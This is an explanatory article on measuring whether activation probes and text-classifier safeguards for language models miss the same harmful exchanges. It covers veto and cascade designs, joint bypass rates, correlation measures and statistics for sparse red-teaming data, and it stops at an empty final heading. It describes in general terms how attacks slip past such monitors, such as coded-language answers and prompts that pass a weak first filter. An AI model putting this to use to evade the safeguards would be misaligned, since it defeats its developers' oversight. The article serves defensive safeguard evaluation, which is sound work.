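# Measuring whether activation probes and text classifiers fail together as AI misuse safeguards

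## Probes, text classifiers and the claim that their failures multiply

Companies that offer large language models to the public try to stop people from using them to plan cyberattacks or build chemical and biological weapons. One safeguard is to train the model to refuse such requests. In the Google DeepMind paper *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) judge current training techniques not robust enough to rely on, so they also monitor the model while people use it. These monitors are of two main kinds. An activation probe is a small classifier that reads the protected model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes on the way to its next word, and scores an exchange for harm. A text classifier, also called a guard model, is a separate model that reads the prompt, the response or both and scores them for harm.

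Some developers run both activation probes and text classifiers. One reason is to save compute, since a probe uses little and can do much of the work that a larger classifier would otherwise do. Another is that developers expect the two to miss different attacks, so that one will usually catch what the other misses. This expectation can be tested, and a developer who wrongly assumes it will think the system is far safer than it is.

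### One exchange through both safeguards

Suppose a user wants instructions for making a toxic agent and hides the request in a piece of fiction. The model splits the prompt into tokens (words or fragments of words), and each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, at every token. A linear probe, the simplest kind, multiplies each number by a weight learned in training and adds up the results to give one score per token. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe built at the AI company Anthropic that uses activations from all layers at once. A moving average smooths the score from token to token, so that a single odd spike does not cause the whole exchange to be flagged, and the probe keeps scoring while the model writes its answer. The probes of Kramár and colleagues cover only the prompt. They take activations from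 one layer in the middle of the model and condense them into a single score.

All this takes very little extra computation, because the protected model has to compute the activations anyway. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running the much smaller Gemma 3 4B as a separate classifier would take about 8 billion per token.

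The text classifier computes its own activations from the text and has no access to the protected model's. Anthropic's earlier system used one classifier for the prompt and another that read only the response, and attackers got past the second with answers in coded language that looked innocent without the prompt. Its successor, the exchange classifier, is a fine-tuned version of Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku. It first scores the prompt alone, then scores the whole exchange so far after each batch of tokens the model produces. The request hidden in fiction might therefore pass at the prompt stage, and the score might rise only once the answer starts to contain real chemistry. A flag at any point cuts the response off.

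A threshold turns a score into a decision about whether to flag an exchange. Suppose the probe's score peaks at 0.6, below its threshold of 0.8, while the text classifier's score peaks at 0.9, above its threshold of 0.85. The exchange bypasses the probe, but the text classifier flags it. Some text classifiers don't produce a score. When Kramár and colleagues prompt a Gemini model to classify an exchange, it returns a verdict directly, so there is no threshold to adjust.

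Lowering a threshold catches more attacks but also interrupts more legitimate users. Harmful exchanges make up a tiny share of real traffic, so even a small false-positive rate can mean many more false alarms than true ones. Developers therefore often fix the false-positive rate first and accept the resulting bypass rate. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compare their classifiers with each threshold set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of ordinary chatbot conversations. Kramár and colleagues choose the threshold that minimises a weighted sum of errors. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack, while one on a legitimate security question that resembles an attack counts less than half as much as a missed attack.

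A safeguard's bypass rate therefore depends on its threshold. A probe that misses 1% of attacks is much more useful if it refuses one harmless conversation in a thousand than if it refuses one in twenty.

### The multiplication claim

If a probe and a text classifier each miss 1% of harmful exchanges and their failures are independent, the classifier misses 1% of the exchanges that got past the probe, just as it misses 1% of the rest. Both therefore miss 1% of 1%, or one harmful exchange in ten thousand. In other words, the joint bypass rate (the share of harmful exchanges that both safeguards fail to flag) equals the product of the two separate bypass rates.

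Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten techniques fail together once in ten billion cases. If they all fail under the same conditions, they fail together 10% of the time, which is no better than using one technique.

Engineers encountered the claim that failures multiply long before language models existed. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, recall the practice of having separate teams write the same program in the hope that the versions would fail independently. If they did, two versions that each fail once in a thousand uses would fail together once in a million. The paper describes such claims as "rarely (if ever) correct". In experiments, the failures of real program versions were quite strongly correlated. The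 multi-version systems were still a lot more reliable on average than single versions, but the gain was much smaller than multiplying the failure rates would predict.

Work on language models mostly leaves this assumption unstated. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) note in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* that developers who stack safeguards rarely state their reasoning. One exception is *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024), which recommends stacking on the grounds that different defences are likely to make uncorrelated mistakes. *CivicShield* (2026), a proposed defence for government chatbots, is more careful. It treats full independence as an idealisation and argues on theoretical grounds that layers using different kinds of features should have only weakly correlated failures.

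For a probe and a text classifier, I think it fair to say, the argument has some force.

An attack written in code words changes the text that the classifier reads, but the protected model still has to work out what the user wants before it can give a harmful answer. That understanding should leave some trace in the activations, where a probe may detect it. Conversely, a prompt may push the activations into a range that the probe learned to associate with harmless traffic, while the text classifier, a separate model with different weights, still gives the prompt a high score.

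*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested whether multiplying two safeguards' miss rates predicts how often both miss the same action. The safeguards screened the actions of AI agents, such as a command to delete a database. On 560 actions that should have been blocked, a set of hand-written text patterns missed 13.4% and a language model acting as judge missed 10.5%. Multiplication predicts a joint miss rate of about 1.4%, and the measured rate was 1.3%. For two language-model judges that each missed 10.5%, it predicts 1.1%, but the measured joint rate was 5.2%.

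Multiplying the failure rates is therefore sometimes nearly right, at least when no attacker adapts to the safeguards, as in Yang's data. The patterns and the judges all take the same action text as input, so different inputs cannot explain why one pair did so much better than the other, though a difference in mechanism might. A probe and a text classifier have different inputs, but both learn to recognize harm from examples, and it is not obvious which of Yang's pairs they resemble more.

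Probes and text classifiers may also learn from the same examples. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues trained their probe on about a quarter of the data they used for their text classifiers. Another text classifier, a fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4, provided the labels, so the probe in effect learned to reproduce its judgements from activations. When that classifier wrongly gave a harmful exchange a low score, training pushed the probe towards the same mistake. Labels taken directly from the process that generated the data gave similar performance, but two probes can perform equally well and still miss different exchanges.

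The training data reflects a policy about what counts as harm. In an earlier Anthropic study, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained both probes and separate classifiers on about 70,000 prompts that Claude models had generated from a constitution, a document that lists permitted and restricted content. If the constitution omits a category of harm, both kinds of safeguard may learn to let it through, even though probes read activations and the classifiers read text.

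Both safeguards also depend on the same prompt, and Littlewood and Strigini point to probability models in which receiving the same inputs is enough to correlate two systems' failures. Alotaibi and Ahmed add that the safeguards around a language model share that model, so an input that moves it off its usual safe behaviour may also disrupt whatever a safeguard derives from it. This applies directly to a probe, but to a text classifier mainly through the response, if the classifier reads it. Alotaibi and Ahmed rightly treat the effect as something to measure, because common origins make overlapping failures plausible but do not determine how large the overlap is.

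Two safeguards that each miss 1% can have a joint bypass rate anywhere from zero to 1%. The multiplication claim's figure of 0.01% is near the low end, but the rate could be lower still. As Littlewood and Strigini note, designers can try to make each layer strongest against the threats most likely to get through the others, and if they succeeded completely, the failures would never coincide.

### Veto, cascade and averaged scores

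The harm from shared misses depends on how the system combines the two verdicts. Under a veto, a flag from either safeguard blocks the exchange, so an attack must bypass both. Let p1 be the probe's bypass rate, p2 the text classifier's and p12 the joint bypass rate. The system's bypass rate is then p12, and each additional shared miss lets through another harmful exchange.

A veto also combines the false alarms of both safeguards. If each wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations, the pair flags up to 0.2%. A developer who wants to stay at 0.1% has to raise the thresholds, and each safeguard then misses more attacks than it did alone. A fair comparison between the pair and a single safeguard therefore holds the total false-positive rate constant. Combining separate measurements can be misleading for false alarms too. Alotaibi and Ahmed estimated a false-refusal rate of 60% for a stack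 of seven safeguards from measurements of each one alone, but measured 83% on the assembled stack.

The opposite rule blocks only when both safeguards flag. Algaith (2019), in *Assessing the Security Benefits of Defence in Depth*, compared the two rules on conventional security tools. For programs that scan code for vulnerabilities, raising an alarm whenever any tool did so improved detection the most, while requiring all the tools to agree reduced false alarms but missed more vulnerabilities.

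For language models the rule usually takes the form of a cascade. A safeguard that needs little compute, such as a probe, screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a text classifier that needs more compute and makes the decision. An attack gets through if it bypasses either one. The bypass rate is therefore p1 + p2 - p12, where p1 is the share of attacks the probe misses, p2 is the share the text classifier misses, and p12 is the share both miss. For example, a probe with a low threshold might miss 2% of attacks and a text classifier 10%. If their failures are independent, p12 is 0.2% and the cascade misses 2 + 10 - 0.2 = 11.8%. If the failures are fully nested, so that the text classifier misses every attack the probe misses, p12 is 2% and the cascade misses 10%.

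| Overlap between the misses (p1 = 2%, p2 = 10%) | Bypass rate under a veto | Bypass rate of the cascade |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 12% |
| Independent | 0.2% | 11.8% |
| Fully nested | 2% | 10% |

Moving from independent to nested failures raises the veto's miss rate tenfold and slightly lowers the cascade's. At these thresholds, the cascade always misses at least as much as the text classifier would alone. Its advantages are that it uses less compute and raises fewer false alarms. In one cascade that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested, only about a tenth of traffic reached the second, more compute-intensive classifier. They could set the first classifier's threshold low because its flags led to a second check rather than a refusal.

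Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that a cascade could slightly outperform its strongest classifier on a fixed test set. They attribute this to uncorrelated errors, because the weak filter cleared more would-be false alarms than real attacks. With fewer false alarms, the strong classifier's threshold can be lowered to catch more attacks. A cascade therefore benefits when its two safeguards make different mistakes on harmless traffic, but it misses more attacks when they make different mistakes on those. They warn that the gain may not hold against an adversary, since an attack that reliably gets past the weak filter never reaches the strong classifier.

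Some cascades mix the rules. Kramár and colleagues give their probe two thresholds. An exchange below the lower one passes, an exchange above the upper one counts as harmful, and a prompted Gemini model classifies the rest. Neither p12 nor the cascade formula gives the bypass rate of such a system, because exchanges outside the middle range are classified by the probe alone.

Score averaging departs further from separate verdicts, because the system compares a weighted average of the two scores with one new threshold. Suppose each safeguard has a threshold of 2 on its own scale, and an exchange scores 1.8 on both. It would bypass either safeguard alone, but a combined system with a threshold of 1.5 would flag it. Lowering the threshold this far may be possible without extra false alarms, because averaging evens out stray high scores on harmless traffic. With equal weights, an exchange that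 scores 2.5 on the probe and 0 on the text classifier averages 1.25 and gets through, although the probe alone would have caught it. Predicting the bypass rate of an averaging system therefore requires the scores themselves, not just a record of which safeguard flagged each exchange. Real systems can combine the methods, as Anthropic's production system does by averaging the scores of exchanges that its probe has escalated.

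The claim that failures multiply applies to the veto, where the system's bypass rate is the joint bypass rate. From here on, combining two safeguards means using a veto unless stated otherwise.

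## Joint and conditional bypass rates on a shared set of attacks

To check whether the joint bypass rate equals the product of the separate rates, an evaluator needs results from both safeguards on the same harmful exchanges. The separate rates don't determine how many exchanges get past both. Suppose a red team (people whom a developer asks to attack its system) collects 1,000 harmful exchanges and runs both safeguards on every one. The probe misses 100, the text classifier misses 50, and 20 exchanges get past both. Therefore, 80 get past only the probe, 30 get past only the classifier, and both safeguards catch the remaining 870.

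| | Text classifier misses | Text classifier flags | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe misses | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Probe flags | 30 | 870 | 900 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Both safeguards must score every exchange, including those the other has flagged. A live system that cuts an exchange off at the first flag never produces the second verdict, so its logs cannot be used to fill the table. The table must also exclude harmless exchanges. Both safeguards flag harmful exchanges more often than harmless ones, so in a mixture their verdicts would look correlated even if their misses on harmful exchanges were independent.

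It also matters that both safeguards see the same prompt, not just the same request. Benchmarks usually consist of harmful requests, called behaviours, each of which many different prompts can try to elicit. An attacker might get a behaviour past the probe with one prompt and past the text classifier with another. That is a shared failure when counting by behaviour, but it may not be when counting by exchange, since each safeguard might flag the prompt that got past the other. Alotaibi and Ahmed show that neither count bounds the other, and they admit that an earlier version of their study mixed the two up.

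### Joint rate, conditional rates and odds ratio

The joint bypass rate in the example is 20 out of 1,000, or 2%. If the two safeguards failed independently, it would be 10% of 5%, which is 0.5%, or five exchanges. The actual number is four times that. Even so, a veto misses only 20 exchanges, while the text classifier alone misses 50.

The 20 exchanges that bypass both safeguards are 20% of the 100 that bypass the probe and 40% of the 50 that bypass the text classifier. These percentages are the two conditional bypass rates, and a developer needs the one for the safeguard already running. Adding the probe to the text classifier catches 60% of the exchanges the classifier misses and lowers the bypass rate from 5% to 2%. Adding the text classifier to the probe catches 80% of the exchanges the probe misses and lowers the rate from 10% to 2%.

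Alotaibi and Ahmed write the general reduction in bypass rate from adding a second safeguard as p1 × (1 - c), where p1 is the first safeguard's bypass rate and c is the share of its misses that the second also misses. The reduction is positive whenever the second safeguard catches any attack that the first misses. Correlated failures make the reduction smaller than the multiplication claim implies, but rarely zero.

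The ratio of the joint rate to the independence prediction, p12 / (p1 × p2), is 4 here. It cannot exceed 1 divided by the larger of the two separate rates, so its maximum in this example is 10. If two safeguards each miss half of all attacks, the ratio cannot exceed 2, even if they miss exactly the same ones. A ratio of 2 can therefore mean mild overlap for one pair of safeguards and total overlap for another.

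The odds ratio has no such ceiling. Among the exchanges that the probe misses, the text classifier misses 20 and flags 80, so its odds of a miss are 0.25. Among those that the probe flags, the text classifier misses 30 and flags 870, so its odds are about 0.034. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 7.25. An odds ratio of 1 means independence, and the ratio becomes infinite when one safeguard misses only exchanges that the other also misses. The odds ratio is easy to mistake for the ratio of the miss rates, which is 6 here because the text classifier misses 20% of the exchanges that the probe misses and 3.3% of those that the probe flags.

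The rate at which the two verdicts agree, which evaluators sometimes report, shows very little of this tendency to fail together. The two safeguards agree on 890 of the 1,000 exchanges, or 89%, and independent safeguards with the same bypass rates would agree on 86%. The two rates are close because the 870 exchanges that both safeguards catch far outnumber the 20 that both miss.

### Phi and its ceiling

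Phi is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to two yes-or-no indicators, here "the probe missed" and "the text classifier missed". Its numerator is the gap between the joint rate and the independence prediction, and its denominator is the product of the two indicators' standard deviations:

phi = (p12 - p1 × p2) / √(p1(1 - p1) × p2(1 - p2))

In the example this is 0.015 / 0.065, or 0.23. Rearranging the formula gives an exact identity for the joint rate:

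p12 = p1 × p2 + phi × √(p1(1 - p1) × p2(1 - p2))

The multiplication claim is the special case in which phi is zero. When bypass rates are low, even a small phi can raise the joint rate to many times what independence predicts. If two safeguards each miss 1% of attacks and phi is 0.1, the joint rate is about 0.11%, eleven times the 0.01% expected under independence. If each safeguard missed half of all attacks, the same phi would only raise the joint rate from 25% to 27.5%.

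The separate bypass rates limit the joint rate, so phi cannot take every value between -1 and 1. The joint rate p12 is at most the smaller of p1 and p2, because two safeguards cannot share more misses than the better one has. It also cannot fall below p1 + p2 - 1, which matters only when the two rates add up to more than 100%. For example, if an attack bypasses one safeguard in 70% of exchanges and the other in 60%, it must bypass both in at least 30%.

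In the example p12 can lie anywhere from zero to 5%. Putting 5% into the formula for phi gives its largest attainable value, 0.69. The shortcut, with p1 as the smaller rate and p2 as the larger, is:

largest phi = √(p1(1 - p2) / (p2(1 - p1)))

The smallest attainable phi in the example is -0.08. A reader who judges 0.23 against a maximum of 1 will therefore underestimate the overlap.

Phi is even less reliable for comparing pairs of safeguards, because it can be the same whether the second safeguard adds nothing or catches most of the attacks the first one misses. Suppose a probe misses 10% of attacks and a text classifier misses 1%, all of which the probe also misses. The probe adds nothing to the text classifier, yet phi is only 0.30, the maximum possible for these miss rates. Now suppose two safeguards each miss 10% of attacks, also with a phi of 0.30. Their joint miss rate is 3.7%, so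 each catches 63% of the attacks the other misses.

*Measuring Dependence between Events* (Pohle, Dimitriadis and Wermuth, 2024) revisits data from the Leicester smallpox epidemic of 1892 and 1893, which statisticians used more than a century ago to debate how to measure dependence. Of 199 vaccinated patients 2 died, and of 158 unvaccinated patients 19 died. The death rate was about twelve times as high without vaccination, but the phi coefficient is only 0.23. Since 158 patients were unvaccinated and only 21 patients died in total, phi could not have exceeded about 0.28. Pohle and colleagues conclude that phi measures how close two events are to being the same event, and is a poor measure of how strongly they depend on each other.

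They recommend two alternatives. For positively correlated failures, Cole's coefficient is phi divided by its largest attainable value. In the bypass example it is 0.33, which means the joint rate is a third of the way from independence (0.5%) to full nesting (5%). Yule's Q rescales the odds ratio to run from -1 to 1 and is 0.76 in the same example.

Q and Cole's coefficient both reach 1 under full nesting, but they can differ widely before that. When bypass rates are low and equal, Q gets close to 1 very quickly as the overlap grows. If two safeguards each miss 1% of attacks and 0.2% of attacks get past both, Q is 0.94 and Cole's coefficient is 0.19. Each safeguard still catches 80% of what the other misses, so Cole's coefficient better reflects the second layer's value.

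### Counting equivalent layers

Phi and its alternatives describe pairs. For a stack of any size, Yang proposes the number of multiplication-equivalent layers, n_mult, which converts a joint bypass rate into the number of independent safeguards that would produce it. For two safeguards,

n_mult = ln p12 / ln g

where g is the geometric mean of the separate rates, √(p1 × p2). In the example g is 7.1%. One layer that misses 7.1% of attacks lets 7.1% through, and two independent layers of that strength let 0.5% through. The actual joint rate of 2% falls in between, and n_mult is 1.48. The pair is worth about one and a half independent layers. For a larger stack, p12 becomes the share of exchanges that every safeguard misses, and g becomes the geometric mean of all their bypass rates.

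Full overlap brings n_mult down to 1 only if the separate rates are equal. If the probe missed everything that the text classifier misses, the joint rate would be 5%, which is below g, and n_mult would be 1.13. This is the floor, the lowest n_mult possible for those two rates, and it rises as the rates move apart. Safeguards that miss 50% and 1% have the same g as the pair in the example, but their floor is 1.74, so a score of 1.74 would mean the weaker one contributes nothing. Yang therefore reports the floor beside every n_mult, along with a rescaled version that is 0 at the floor and 1 under independence, and is 0.40 for the example. A result above 2 for a pair means that the misses coincide less often than independence predicts. If no exchange in the sample bypasses both safeguards, the data give only a lower bound on n_mult.

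A stack can have a high n_mult and still let many attacks through. For example, two independent safeguards that each miss half of all attacks have an n_mult of exactly 2, but a quarter of the attacks bypass both.

The figure can also fall when the veto has not got any worse. Suppose new training lets the probe catch 40 of the 80 exchanges that it alone used to miss. The probe's bypass rate drops from 10% to 6% and the joint rate stays at 2%, so n_mult drops from 1.48 to 1.35 and phi rises from 0.23 to 0.33. The veto still lets through exactly the same exchanges, so the extra training has neither helped nor hurt it. Yang observed this in practice when extra rules for cloud services cut one layer's miss rate by a fifth but left the stack's joint misses unchanged.

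Reliability engineers have long used a different measure of shared failure, the beta factor. It is the probability that a common cause that disables one redundant component also disables the others. A conditional bypass rate is the nearest equivalent for safeguards, although it also counts misses that coincide by chance. Both measures rise with overlap, whereas n_mult falls, and neither gives the effective number of layers in a stack.

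Take two safeguards with equal bypass rates and a conditional bypass rate of 20%. If each misses 10% of attacks, 2% get past both and n_mult is 1.70. If each misses 1%, 0.2% get past both and n_mult is 1.35. Adding the second safeguard cuts the misses fivefold in either case. If the two failed independently, it would cut them tenfold at a bypass rate of 10% and a hundredfold at 1%, so the more accurate pair falls much further short of independence.

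### Comparing at the same false-positive rate

The joint misses, the conditional rates, phi and n_mult can all change if either threshold moves, so the evaluator has to fix both thresholds before filling in the table, usually by choosing a false-positive rate.

Suppose the probe and the text classifier each flag 100 of 100,000 harmless conversations, and 20 of these are the same conversations. The veto flags 180, so its false-positive rate is 0.18%, while each safeguard's own rate is 0.1%. Comparing the veto's 2% bypass rate with the text classifier's 5% is then unfair, because the text classifier flags 80 fewer harmless conversations.

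The evaluator can correct for this by lowering the text classifier's threshold until it also flags 180 harmless conversations on its own. Suppose it then misses 35 harmful exchanges instead of 50. Adding the probe, which brings the misses down to 20, would then catch 15 more exchanges, half the 30 that the original comparison suggested. If the text classifier missed only 15 at the lower threshold, a developer would do better to drop the probe, unless it was there to save compute. The two-by-two table doesn't show how many exchanges the text classifier would miss at the lower threshold, so the evaluator needs its scores or a second run at that threshold.

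The other remedy is to raise both thresholds until the veto flags only 100 harmless conversations, which changes all four counts in the table. Many pairs of thresholds give that total, since a strict probe can go with a lenient text classifier or the reverse. The evaluator should choose a pair using different exchanges from those used to count the misses. Otherwise the combined safeguards get an unfair advantage, because they have many more settings to try than a single safeguard.

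*A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) examines the medical version of a veto, in which doctors treat a patient as positive if either of two tests is positive. It uses records of patients who took the same stool test for bowel cancer twice. The first test caught 9 of 10 cancers. The pair should have caught 99% of cancers if the two tests had failed independently, or 94.5% if their failures had a correlation of 0.5. But the repeat test also missed the one cancer that the first had missed, and it raised false alarms in another 48 of 1,299 healthy patients, about 37 per thousand. Ten cancers are too few to estimate the gain in detection precisely, but the increase in false alarms is clear.

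The two tests tended to raise false alarms in the same patients, so together they wrongly flagged 13.6% of healthy patients, rather than the roughly 19% expected if their false alarms had been independent. Overlap would likewise lower the combined false-positive rate of a probe and a text classifier. When either one can veto a conversation, a developer therefore wants them to miss different attacks but wrongly flag the same harmless conversations. Measuring the overlap in false positives requires a separate two-by-two table, built from harmless traffic.

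Badly chosen thresholds can make a statistic that compares two safeguards meaningless. Alotaibi and Ahmed set each adjustable safeguard to flag 1% of a collection of ordinary instructions, then ran all the safeguards on 800 attack prompts. A filter for improbable text and a probe on an early layer flagged none of the 800. The study counted an attack as successful if the prompt got past the safeguard and the model gave a harmful answer. Because these two safeguards blocked nothing, success depended only on the model, and phi between them was 1.000.

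Neither mechanism was doing anything at that threshold, so the result only looks like perfectly correlated failure. If the study had counted bypasses instead, phi would have been undefined, because it can be computed only when each safeguard misses some exchanges and catches others. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend scoring the unprotected model on the same prompts as a control. If a safeguard's results match the control's, the safeguard is not changing the outcome, and its correlation with other safeguards does not reflect how it works.

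### Score correlations and McNemar's test

Probes and many text classifiers produce scores, which can be compared without thresholds using rank correlation. This measures how similarly the two safeguards order the exchanges from least to most suspicious. It is 1 when the orders are identical and -1 when one is the reverse of the other. Rank correlation can be a poor guide to the joint bypass rate, which depends only on the exchanges that both safeguards score low, because most of the ranking involves other exchanges.

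Two safeguards' scores can have a high rank correlation even when no exchange bypasses both. In a contrived example, a probe and a text classifier each rank the same 1,000 exchanges. They place the same 150 at the bottom, but in opposite orders, and agree on the order of the other 850. The rank correlation is 0.99. The text classifier misses its lowest 50, which the probe ranks 101st to 150th from the bottom. The probe misses only its lowest 100, so it catches all 50 exchanges that the classifier misses, and the joint bypass rate is zero.

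Now suppose the safeguards rank the 100 lowest-scoring attacks identically and the other 900 in opposite orders. The rank correlation is -0.46, yet all 50 attacks that the text classifier misses also bypass the probe. The joint rate is 5%, the highest the separate rates allow.

Pohle and colleagues explain that if the separate rates of two yes-or-no events are known, a single number such as phi is enough to recover their joint rate. With two scores, a single number summarizes a whole joint distribution, and we can't recover the share of attacks that both safeguards miss from it without further assumptions.

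A common assumption is that the scores follow a bivariate normal distribution. Under this assumption, a correlation of about 0.5, called the tetrachoric correlation, would reproduce the table in the example. The assumption matters most where both scores are low, but the evaluator has the fewest exchanges there to check it against. An evaluator who has both sets of scores does not need the assumption and can count the exchanges that fall below both thresholds.

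McNemar's test is easy to misread here because it starts from the right table but only compares the safeguards' bypass rates. It uses only the exchanges on which the safeguards disagree, here the 80 that only the probe misses and the 30 that only the text classifier misses. If the bypass rates were the same, these counts should be about equal. The test statistic is (80 - 30)² / (80 + 30), or 22.7, which is strong evidence that the text classifier misses fewer attacks than the probe. It isn't evidence about whether their failures are independent, because the formula leaves out the 20 joint misses.

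If the 80 and the 30 stay fixed and the total stays at 1,000, McNemar's statistic is 22.7 regardless of the number of joint misses. With 3 joint misses, the odds ratio is about 1.1 and the failures are close to independent. With 500, the odds ratio is about 81. A non-significant McNemar result is equally uninformative about overlap. If each safeguard misses 50 exchanges, the statistic is zero whether they share 49 of them or none. The test for dependence on a table like this is Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability that independent safeguards with these totals would produce at least this much overlap.

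McNemar's test is appropriate for comparing attack success with and without a safeguard. Alotaibi and Ahmed used it this way to test a safeguard that has the model answer several altered copies of a prompt and takes a vote. Of their paired attempts, 43 succeeded only without the safeguard and 15 succeeded only with it, so the safeguard made a difference.

Paired comparisons can mislead researchers who assume that the components of a better-performing stack are more independent. Yang found that text patterns plus a language-model judge beat pairs of judges in all 12 comparisons on one collection of agent actions. On a held-out collection, where the patterns missed more than half of the harmful actions, that combination did better in at most one of the 12 comparisons. Yang withdrew the result because such comparisons don't separate independence from accuracy.

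### Which figure answers which question

If an evaluator publishes the four counts, the thresholds and the corresponding table for harmless traffic, readers can calculate nearly everything above. Fanshawe and colleagues ask for the same reporting in medical studies, which often omit the correlation between tests. Each figure that uses the joint misses also needs a confidence interval, because there are only twenty of them.

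| Question | Figure to use | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| What share of these attacks gets past a veto? | Joint bypass rate | 2% |
| What would the probe add to the text classifier? | Share of the text classifier's misses that the probe also misses | 40%, so the probe catches 60% |
| What would the text classifier add to the probe? | Share of the probe's misses that the text classifier also misses | 20%, so the text classifier catches 80% |
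| How wrong is it to multiply the separate rates? | Joint rate divided by the product of the separate rates | 4 |
| Do the failures depend on each other at all? | Odds ratio, with Fisher's exact test | 7.25 |
| How close is the overlap to the most that the separate rates allow? | Phi divided by its largest attainable value | 0.23 / 0.69 = 0.33 |
| How many independent layers is the stack worth? | n_mult, with its floor | 1.48, floor 1.13 |
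| Does one safeguard miss fewer attacks than the other? | McNemar's test | 80 against 30 |
| Is the pair better than one safeguard with a lower threshold? | Bypass rates at the same total false-positive rate | Needs the scores or a second run |

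## Estimating joint failures from scarce and selected red-teaming data

When safeguards are good, an evaluator has far fewer than 20 joint bypasses to count. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested their probe and text classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teamers. If two safeguards each missed 70 (1%) of 7,000 attacks and failed independently, the expected number of joint bypasses would be 0.7. An evaluator who found none would learn little, because independent safeguards would give that result about half the time, and safeguards that fail together three times as often would still give it about one time in eight.

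### What a count of zero rules out

When red-teaming finds no joint bypasses, the usual interval of the estimate plus or minus two standard errors is useless, because the estimated standard error is zero and the interval has no width. *How many to sample?*, a guide to monitoring animal welfare, explains that exact methods are more accurate when a rate is close to zero. The Clopper-Pearson interval is one such method. Its upper limit is the rate at which a count as low as the observed one, or lower, would occur 2.5% of the time. Its lower limit is the rate at which a count as high as the observed one, or higher, would occur 2.5% of the time.

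In the earlier example, with 20 joint bypasses in 1,000 exchanges, the interval runs from 1.2% to 3.1%. If the two safeguards failed independently, we would expect a rate of 0.5%, so chance alone is a poor explanation for the overlap. The conditional rates are less certain because they have smaller denominators. The probe missed 20 of the 50 exchanges that the text classifier missed, or 40%, with an interval of 26% to 55%.

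When the count is zero, only the upper limit matters, and evaluators usually assign the whole 5% error probability to it. The limit is the rate p that solves (1 - p)^n = 0.05, which is about 3/n for large n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends this "rule of three" for drug trials in which nobody suffered a particular side effect. For 7,000 attacks, the rule gives an upper limit of 0.043%, more than four times the 0.01% expected from multiplying the two safeguards' miss rates. The conditional rate is just as loosely bounded. If none of the probe's 70 misses also bypasses the text classifier, the true share could still be about 4%, compared with 1% if the safeguards failed independently.

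These limits are upper bounds, so quoting them as estimates can overstate the failure rate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that assigning frequencies by the rule of three can make side effects that no trial observed look more common than they are. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for adverse effects. For safeguards, that means asking how hard the red-teamers tried and whether the grader would have recognized a successful attack.

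If the two safeguards really are independent, an evaluator needs about 60,000 attacks to show that the joint bypass rate is at most twice the product of their individual rates. That many attacks should produce six joint bypasses, which would put the upper limit on the joint rate just under 0.02%.

Yang had this problem when pairing text patterns with language-model judges to screen agents' actions. In one collection of 129 harmful actions, every judge caught all the actions that the patterns missed. Without any joint misses, Yang could get only lower bounds on n_mult, between 1.39 and 1.56, and could not tell which pairing was best.

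Across all 560 harmful actions, phi between the patterns and each of four judges was close to zero. Yang then tried to establish independence with an equivalence test, which a pair passes only if its whole confidence interval lies within limits chosen in advance, here an odds ratio between 0.5 and 2. No pair passed after correction for multiple testing. For one pair, which had two joint misses, the 90% interval ran from 0.31 to 10.02. All four pairs passed a looser test that required phi to be within 0.30 of zero, but so did a pair of judges with an odds ratio of 8.5, so Yang disregarded it. When there are few joint misses, a phi near zero means only that the evaluator has not detected a correlation.

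Anthropic's red-teaming also found few failures. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues count a high-risk vulnerability when one attack draws sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. Red-teamers found one in about 198,000 attempts on the production system, which combines a probe with a text classifier, and two in 226,000 attempts on a text classifier alone. The exact confidence intervals are 0.0001 to 0.028 vulnerabilities per thousand attempts for the production system and 0.001 to 0.032 for the text classifier alone. These counts are too small to show that the probe made the system harder to break.

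### Attacks from the same source

All these intervals treat each attack as an independent try, but a red-teamer who finds a trick will reuse it. Suppose 20 red-teamers each contribute 50 of the 1,000 exchanges in the example, and all 20 joint bypasses come from one of them using the same trick. Another group of 20 people might have included nobody who knew that trick, or three people who did.

The evaluator can account for this by resampling whole red-teamers, a method called a cluster bootstrap. Each round draws 20 red-teamers at random from the original 20, allowing repeats, and recalculates the joint rate using all 50 exchanges from each. After a few thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the results forms the interval. The red-teamer whose trick caused the joint failures is absent from some rounds and appears three times in others, so the interval runs from 0% to 6%, compared with 1.2% to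 3.1% when the exchanges were treated as independent.

Alotaibi and Ahmed resampled behaviours rather than red-teamers, because their prompts came from automated searches. With 100 behaviours, the 95% interval for phi between two safeguards had a median width of 0.34. In one run, phi between their two probes was 0.64, with an interval from 0.46 to 0.81. If a small group of red-teamers works through the same short list of behaviours, the evaluator should compute one interval by resampling red-teamers and another by resampling behaviours, and report the wider one.

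Resampling doesn't help when the data contain no joint bypasses, since every resample will also contain none. The evaluator can still apply the rule of three to the number of red-teamers. If 140 red-teamers make 50 attempts each and nobody gets past both safeguards, up to about 2% of similar red-teamers might succeed with the same effort. This rate per red-teamer is often more useful than a rate per attack, because one person with a working method can reuse it.

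A different problem arises if the same red-teamer contributed to both the training data and the test set. Both safeguards may have learned that person's tricks, in which case the measured joint bypass rate will be lower than the rate for attacks from other people. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues avoided this by testing only on exchanges from red-teamers whose work had never been used in classifier training.

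### Keeping only the attacks that worked

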